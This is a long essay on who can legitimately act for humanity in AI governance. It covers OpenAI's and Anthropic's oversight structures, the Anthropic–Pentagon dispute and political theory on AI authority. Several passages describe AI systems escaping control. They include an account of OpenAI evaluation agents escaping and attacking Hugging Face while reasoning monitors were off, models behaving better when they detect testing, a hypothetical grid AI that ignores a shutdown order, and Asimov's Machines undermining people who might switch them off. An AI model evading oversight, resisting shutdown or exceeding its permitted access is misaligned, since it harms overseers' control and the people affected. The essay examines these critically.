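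Employees, rather than a court or regulator, forced the directors to reverse the dismissal. Nearly all of the roughly 770 threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had also expected to sell shares at a high price. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. That follows from the Charter, which puts humanity above the firm. But the employees would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had made no such promise.

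It is unclear how far the board was acting for humanity. According to a summary OpenAI published in 2024, a law firm's review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This weakens the popular account in which a board concerned with safety lost to financial interests. But directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them also can't check whether his products are safe.

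### What the attorneys general obtained

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. That October the two officials allowed a revised restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares now worth close to $200 billion.

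Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign, considers OpenAI's restructuring "a major loss for the public" but thinks one concession is crucial. It requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. In September 2026 the campaign's lawyers reviewed OpenAI's promises and what anyone could tell about whether it had kept them.

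| Commitment | The campaign's finding |
| --- | --- |
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Kept |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In doubt, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face |
| A safety committee can halt the release of a model | Kept |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | In doubt, with no sign of any staff for oversight |
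| Most of the company's directors are independent | In doubt, because several have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Still open |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | Still open |

The lawyers examined 20 commitments and rated five as kept. They presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight because they saw no sign of a breach, though little about these was public. They thought it might have broken three. The attorneys general can see more because OpenAI's leaders have to meet their offices regularly, but nobody has published what happens at those meetings. Voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general and can remove them, but OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity, and only about one in 200 people live in those two states.

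OpenAI has since filled one of the gaps by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

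### A committee that can stop a release

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release if necessary. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said it had also caused delays by asking for more data, and he reported no pushback.

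His testimony is good evidence that people inside an AI company can slow it down for the sake of its mission, but outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its power. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before it from what OpenAI and others disclosed. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of its evaluations, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents then escaped again and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its usual software for monitoring models' reasoning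 had not been running on these evaluations.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. Its members are part-time directors, and its best-known power is to halt a release, but this harm came from a model that OpenAI was still testing. Its remit also covers development, but it can act on that only if somebody tells it what the engineers have found. In court, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which would mean that the company is largely checking itself.

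OpenAI's own account is more favourable. The company assigned the committee to oversee the investigation into the attack and promised new safeguards. In its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI points out that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside organisations that will work on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors may well notice problems that part-time directors would miss, but OpenAI chose the assessors and will decide what to do about their findings.

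The first yearly report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by late November, so the public has no official account of what the committee did that summer.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on it. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jury decided that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.

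Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* explains that the jury did not consider the merits of the case. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a duty to the public. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying that the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities". The court does not appear to have decided any such appeal by late November. Musk's company xAI has a separate trade secrets appeal before the same court.

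Musk was an awkward person to defend humanity's interests because he runs a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk could have had that motive and still been right about the charity. People with the money and patience to sue a company this size often have their own reasons. But the suit was useful to the public because Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath, and much of what is publicly known about the safety committee comes from their answers.

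### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so it had to design its own oversight. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the design. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal form lets directors weigh that purpose against profit, but shareholders normally choose the directors. Delaware also lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance the two, so a member of the public harmed by Anthropic's models could not use this law to complain that the company had neglected its purpose.

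Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says the company has insulated them from any financial interest in its success. The trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the share they elect was to grow over time and as the company raised more money. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

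By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of those four was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, which was not a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Shareholders also had a way around the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains that they could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The pseudonymous writer loops found no such rule in the company's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic calls this arrangement a failsafe. It has a sensible purpose, since trustees who pick their own successors might otherwise be impossible to remove, however badly they behaved. But it gives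 the power to remove trustees to the investors they are supposed to restrain.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
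| F | The seven founders, through a company of their own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The trust | Who fills most of the seats on the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders, so the founders may be a greater threat to the trust than impatient shareholders are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who run the company can now override the body meant to guard its mission. They may care more about that mission than an investment fund would, and the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But each founder holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, so a delayed product would cost them money too.

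The trust's majority on the board may also depend on the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which reposts a news report, states that the trust directly elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must agree, and the founders will probably control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, will sit on the committee, and that Nasdaq's rules, which would normally discourage this, permit it because the trust controls the board.

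NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that even with a reliable majority on the board, the trust could not dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would have to persuade its elected directors to dismiss him, and they would then have to deal with the staff's reaction, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The trust will probably become more powerful once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company then, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

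Listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware's statute, shareholders who want to challenge how a private company balances profit and purpose must together own at least 2 percent of it, which would be about $30 billion of shares at Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a pension fund or a rich critic could now bring such a case. They would struggle to win, because the statute protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal stake, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

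In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make decisions that affect everybody. Amodei answered, "Honestly, no one," and offered this as a reason for regulating the industry. A year later, Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but Amodei had already acknowledged that nobody elected him to make decisions that affect everybody.

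### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling more dangerous models published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

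Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. If it stopped while others continued, the most dangerous models would still appear, and a less careful company might build them. But this was just as true in 2023, when it made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to carry on, and the new policy does not require Anthropic to pause in that situation.

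Nobody outside the company could prevent the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board could amend it after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise on changes but not veto them. The public listing adds another pressure. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic does warn in its prospectus that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which would at least make it hard for shareholders to claim that a pause was unexpected.

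### Agents without principals

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals". They think such guardians are a mistake for investors and possibly for everyone else. A principal can usually instruct and dismiss his agent, but mission guardians act for society, which can do neither.

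Critics of such arrangements usually predict that the directors meant to guard the company's promise will do too little. A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to pay a director for it. The company also needs new money from investors and has to keep its founders and staff, many of whom own shares. Directors earn nothing by resisting all these groups, so they will probably give way.

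Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think the same lack of accountability can also make guardians do too much. They especially worry about what they call "double trouble", when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians intended. Their main example is an ice cream company.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's "social mission" to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, they settled disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's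 was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter place OpenAI's board in the same category. When it tried to remove Altman in 2023, it nearly wiped out the investors, and most of its members then lost their seats. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it. Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis so far because a large majority of its shareholders could dismiss its guardians. They call this power a "kill switch" and predict that few companies will deliberately appoint guardians without one.

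### The case for guardians

Two failures are not many, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians may work well elsewhere. Nobody has listed the compromises that the Ben & Jerry's directors won in private over two decades, and the public learned of the two delays at OpenAI only because somebody sued. (Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

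In the ice cream case, the directors failed partly because they had too little power to enforce their decision. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever controlled enough of the business to give the licensee permanent rights anyway. OpenAI's board had a similar problem, because it could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff. Both boards had one drastic power and few smaller ones, so a disagreement could easily turn into a crisis. A safety committee that can ask for more data, or delay one model for a month, has less reason to take a drastic step.

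Fried and Reiter say that a kill switch makes guardians less able to harm investors but also less able to protect the public. They leave open whether guardians whom investors cannot remove would be good for society. Investors in both companies knew that their financial interests might not come first, and OpenAI had advised its early backers to think of an investment as something like a donation. Guardians who sacrifice some profit to prevent a disaster are doing what investors were told they might do.

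Removing the guardians would not make an AI company accountable to humanity either. Its directors would then answer to shareholders, who can hold them to account but do not represent the public. It would be better to make the guardians answer to someone who does. OpenAI's guardians already do to some extent, since two attorneys general can take them to court, but nearly all of the guardians also help to run the business. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and are probably more independent. However, no public official has agreed terms with Anthropic like those that bind OpenAI, and the only people known to be able to overrule its trust are inside the company or own shares in it.

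Fried and Reiter also raise an objection that better guardians could not meet. If the guardians of one company hold back a profitable product, a company without guardians can sell it instead, so the first company's investors lose money and the public may be no safer. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company will sometimes stop anyway, though OpenAI did so only after its models had attacked somebody. OpenAI now says that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it wants shared ones. Similarly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

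## Who has the better claim when a government and an AI company disagree?

Voters can dismiss an elected government, whereas Dario Amodei has said that nobody elected him. A government therefore seems the obvious replacement if the guardians inside an AI company cannot hold it to its promise. But a government also buys AI and uses it, sometimes in war. It may want fewer limits, as any customer might, and as an overseer it has the power to punish a supplier who insists on them.

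### The argument from elections

In April 2026 Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, wrote that operational control of the military belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company", as the radio station WFMD reported.

1. Whoever decides how to use a powerful technology has power over the people it affects.
2. Nobody should have such power unless those people can remove him.
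3. Citizens can remove their government, but not a company's executives.
4. So the government should decide, and the company should not.

This argument does not require the government to be wiser than the company. But the government in step 4 includes the legislature and the courts, so an official who ignores a statute cannot rely on the argument. Step 2 also covers everyone subject to the power, not only citizens. About 77 million people voted for Donald Trump in 2024, less than 1% of people alive. By the all-affected principle, a family living beside an Iranian air base has a stake in how the American military uses AI, but it cannot vote in American elections and did not choose Anthropic's executives.

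### What each side demanded

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, fought over this question. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision to do so, and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare largely because he did not think Claude was reliable enough. On surveillance, the company argued that AI had changed what was possible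 "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

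Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and the formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called the company hostile, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

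### Two courts

The Department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin ruled for the company in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
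| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Department skipped | They denied Anthropic a fair hearing | They made no difference to the result |
| Result | The designation is void, and an injunction blocks it | The Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The majority reasoned that a company which trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how it works, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But motive was irrelevant under this statute, so a sincere wish to protect humanity would be no defence. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the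 statute did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The different statutes explain most of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin reviewed the designation along with posts by Trump and Hegseth that attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The Washington judges reviewed a single procurement order and found that it had no connection to the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

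Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Both rulings stand for now, so the Department can exclude Claude under one statute but not the other.

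### Was Anthropic refusing or imposing?

The government's best argument is that soldiers may come to depend on a model, and if Claude declined a task in the middle of an operation, people could die before anyone found a replacement. The Department could point to one real refusal, in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic helped to resolve the problem, but soldiers could not wait for such help during an air raid. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The power to grant or refuse exceptions during a battle would give the company some control over how it was fought.

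Some people may be glad that Anthropic objects to mass surveillance, but another supplier could object to defending Taiwan or to helping a president it dislikes. If suppliers can attach moral conditions to equipment that an army depends on, voters lose some of their control over the army, whatever they think of those conditions.

Anthropic's reply is that it had only declined to sell something. According to Lin, the two limits were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Once it had delivered a model, it could not change it, shut it down or see what the Department asked it. Anthropic offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said that he had "many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic was therefore much more like the engineer who would not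 load the balloons than the only maker of a vaccine.

Anthropic also had a reason to think "lawful" was too weak a limit. A promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law does not yet address a technology or where the customer writes the rules. No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

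On these facts, Anthropic was mostly refusing. The main exception is the demand for a phone call, and if Anthropic had made that a condition of supply, the Department would have been right to stop doing business with it. The Department was free to do so anyway, and no court has said otherwise. Notice & Comment points out that the Department could have wound down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

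Hegseth's post went much further: a defence contractor that used Claude for its payroll would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin held that the government had acted as a sovereign and not as a buyer. Any buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but only a state can order everyone else to stop buying from that supplier.

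Anthropic did not bypass any check. No law obliged it to sell, the government never used the Defense Production Act, and the company took its complaint to court. It would have done so if it had signed the contract and secretly trained Claude to fail at surveillance. The Department, however, skipped procedures that Congress had set to guard against mistakes. Both courts recognised this, though only Judge Lin thought it mattered.

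The government has the better claim to decide how its armed forces use AI, within laws that Congress can change, and Anthropic has the better claim to decide whether it will help. Congress would be the right body to settle the two limits. A contract is a poor substitute for a law because Anthropic could drop its limits, as it dropped its pledge to pause, and voters would have no say.

Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. He told CNBC that the company refused to do "the things that we need them to do", including weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview). But RedState, which is not sympathetic to the company, reports that Anthropic does allow Claude to be used for weapons development. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026)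 describes a pro-government brief that cites Anthropic's own warnings about the threat AI poses to the world. A company that claims a special duty to humanity because its product is dangerous should expect governments to cite that danger when they argue against it.

### Leading for the good of mankind

"All lawful uses" is a reasonable standard if legislatures are free to decide what is lawful. But the Trump administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI, arguing that the United States must lead the world in it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

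Companies have made a similar case. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and warned that China was catching up. It described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, which implied that a lead for American firms would benefit free people everywhere. Reuters reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules.

Such claims assume that somebody will build very powerful AI, that the world will be safer if a free country builds it first, and that regulation slows the free country down. This reasoning does not show that a particular rule has to go, even though many people outside the United States and China might well prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. A month-long safety test uses up little of a one-year lead, and a lead is worth less if the leader cannot control what it builds. The agents that broke into Hugging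 Face were American. A Chinese official can also make the same argument with the countries swapped, and each country can then cite the other's haste as evidence of an emergency.

Congress has not accepted the argument as it applies to state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too onerous. The funding threat comes closer to a bypass than the lawsuits do, because a judge decides the lawsuits, while the threat uses money Congress approved for broadband to seek what the Senate had just refused. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful models, is still due to take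 effect in January 2027.

A reasonable argument for pre-emption, the replacement of state law by federal law, is that California's rules can shape a model used by people in Ohio, who have no vote for California's legislature. Voters in both states elect the Congress that would pass a national statute. But this argument supports replacing state rules only if federal rules take their place. It also applies outside the United States, since people in Nairobi use the same model and cannot vote in state or federal elections.

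### A smart president and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, while the heads of the AI companies were discussing whether to slow down, Trump rejected the idea of guardrails. Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

An elected president is a check on a company, and voters chose this one, but he cannot check himself. The Pentagon dispute was about what the president's own department might do with AI, and in that case his proposal would let the party claiming to act for humanity oversee itself. Even people who trust Trump's judgement would also have to trust his successors', which was Locke's worry about good princes.

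On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the appeals court. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

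Companies can start on voluntary promises at once, while a statute might take years, and an auditor may find things that a company would rather not know. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as deceptive, which gives the accord a little indirect force. But nobody can sue under the accord itself, and a company can leave whenever it likes. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, so the overseer would answer to one of the people who signed. Legislators had no vote on the text, and neither did the governments of the other countries where these companies sell their models.

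### How China and the United Nations put it

China's government also says it wants AI to benefit humanity, but it presents itself as the defender of countries that the leading AI powers might shut out. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Many poorer countries have good reason to like this message, because American export controls limit who may buy the best chips. But China's citizens cannot vote out the leaders who claim to speak for humanity. A rule against interfering with other countries' AI would also protect China's surveillance from criticism.

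The United Nations bases its claim on its membership. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member. This is the widest forum available, but it counts governments rather than people, and many of those governments are unelected. It also has no power to stop anyone. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

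A year later the United States and China agreed to a dialogue of their own. The American name for it included "Super Intelligence", while China's statement referred only to AI. Talks between the two leading countries may well make an accident less likely for everyone. But the other six and a half billion people are not represented in them, and proposals for broader oversight by governments would have to include them.

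### People abroad

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, who already had votes and constitutional rights. The company's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so a Brazilian whose messages American agencies collect gained nothing from the limit.

The Constitution does little for foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that they have no rights under it, except in some places that the United States effectively controls. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton's government linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owner denied this and sued. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit, the court that Anthropic is now asking for a rehearing, dismissed his case because it raised a political question that judges could not decide.

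International law binds the United States abroad, but outside courts have little power to enforce it. The Geneva Conventions protect civilians and prisoners, and American military courts can punish soldiers who break the laws of war, but those courts belong to the state that is fighting. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by backing armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn its general consent to be sued there, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It has never joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on several of that court's judges.

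Other governments have some influence over the companies. The European Union's AI Act applies to American firms that sell in Europe, but it exempts military uses. Allies can refuse to share bases or intelligence, which may restrain the Pentagon more than any court, though it helps only people whose governments are allies. Congress can ban a weapon or stop funding a war, and American voters sometimes care a great deal about foreigners. Benvenisti would say Congress and the voters owe foreigners a hearing.

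The outside groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit include retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. None of them represented people in the countries where the Department might use an autonomous weapon.

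## Could an AI system, or a group armed with one, claim to act for humanity?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which people should decide what Claude does, but Isaac Asimov had long before imagined machines that decide for themselves. In his early stories, the First Law forbids every robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines run the world economy under the same law. Members of the Society for Humanity, who want to get rid of the Machines, start losing their positions because of small errors in production. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. They have widened the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, and because humanity depends on them, they damage the careers of people who might switch them off.

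Stephen Byerley, who leads the world government, objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and wars that it did not understand had always shaped its future. This is a weak defence, because people who misunderstand an economy can still vote against the government that runs it, but they have no chance to oppose a bypass they haven't noticed.

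In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Daneel turns the idea into a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the others and puts humanity before any individual. His companion Giskard applies it by allowing a plot to slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he thinks this will drive people to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure he is right, and the doubt destroys him. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that robots could never decide how to use the law. He says an injury to a person can be judged, but "Humanity is an abstraction." His solution is to merge everyone into a single shared mind, whose good would be easier to measure. This would leave no separate people to disagree, unlike Hobbes's account, in which a crowd becomes one person by having a representative.

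### The case for obeying a wiser machine

Suppose an AI system runs a national power grid. During a heatwave, its operators notice odd behaviour and order it to shut down. It calculates that the blackout would kill thousands of people, and it keeps running.

The best defence of such a machine is Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it holds that authorities exist to help people act on the reasons they already have. An engineer at the grid, for example, wants to prevent blackouts. If she would prevent more of them by following the system's instructions than by relying on her own calculations, the system passes Raz's test. She should then stop weighing each instruction against her own opinion, because if she overrode the system whenever she disagreed, she would lose much of the benefit of its better judgement.

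The test does not require an authority to be human or elected. But Raz applied it person by person and subject by subject. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though most other people were. The grid system could therefore have authority over the engineer about tonight's load but not about whether the country should burn coal.

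Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so even an excellent matchmaker has no authority over whom you marry. He also thought people needed a reliable way to know that an authority passes the test. Ten good summers would be fair evidence about how the grid system will manage the eleventh, but there is no comparable record for a machine that governs a country. Developers have also found that models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and behave better as a result, so good evaluation results are weaker evidence than they look.

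### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund separates three claims that defenders of rule by the wise tend to treat as one: that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know the answers better than others, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two but rejects the third, replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

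He thinks a right to rule needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He also points out that any group selected for its knowledge may share a bias that nobody has identified. If graduates had extra votes, one could correct for their wealth or race and still miss something that skews their judgement. The same worry applies to a model that engineers selected for scoring well on whatever they knew how to measure.

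Someone might answer that a machine's record could become so good that no reasonable person would dispute it. Estlund's own theory gives this answer some support. He describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells passengers to help the injured. A passenger who refuses still ought to obey, because withholding his consent would be wrong. Similarly, the grid system could perhaps order engineers out of a substation that is about to explode. But the attendant has authority only over one urgent task that everybody can see is necessary, and she loses it when the rescuers arrive. It would not entitle her to lock them out, even if she thought she was doing a better job.

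### The handover debate

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover". He rejected the view that AIs should replace humanity, but found it plausible that people might serve their own interests best by putting AIs in control, provided the AIs were aligned, meaning they reliably had the aims people wanted them to have. Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (2026), a newsletter post by an investor, lists five proposals from weakest to strongest.

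| Proposal | What the AI would do | What people could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemalist AI | Serve as soldiers loyal to democracy, not to any leader | Elect and dismiss governments |
| President Claude | Stand for president and govern if it wins | Vote it out |
| Parliament of Angels | Vote on each citizen's behalf in a legislature of AIs | Override their own AI |
| Night Watchman | Keep the peace | Govern themselves in other matters |
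| God | Arrange the world as it sees fit | Only what it allows |

Alexander argues that a liberal state is a service provider. A city would let robots collect the rubbish if they could do it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. This is close to Raz's service conception, and Alexander is right that officials have no special claim to rule just because they are human. But rubbish collectors don't decide how much of the city's budget to spend on rubbish. People use elections partly to settle which services they want, so providing services well doesn't give a machine the right to choose them.

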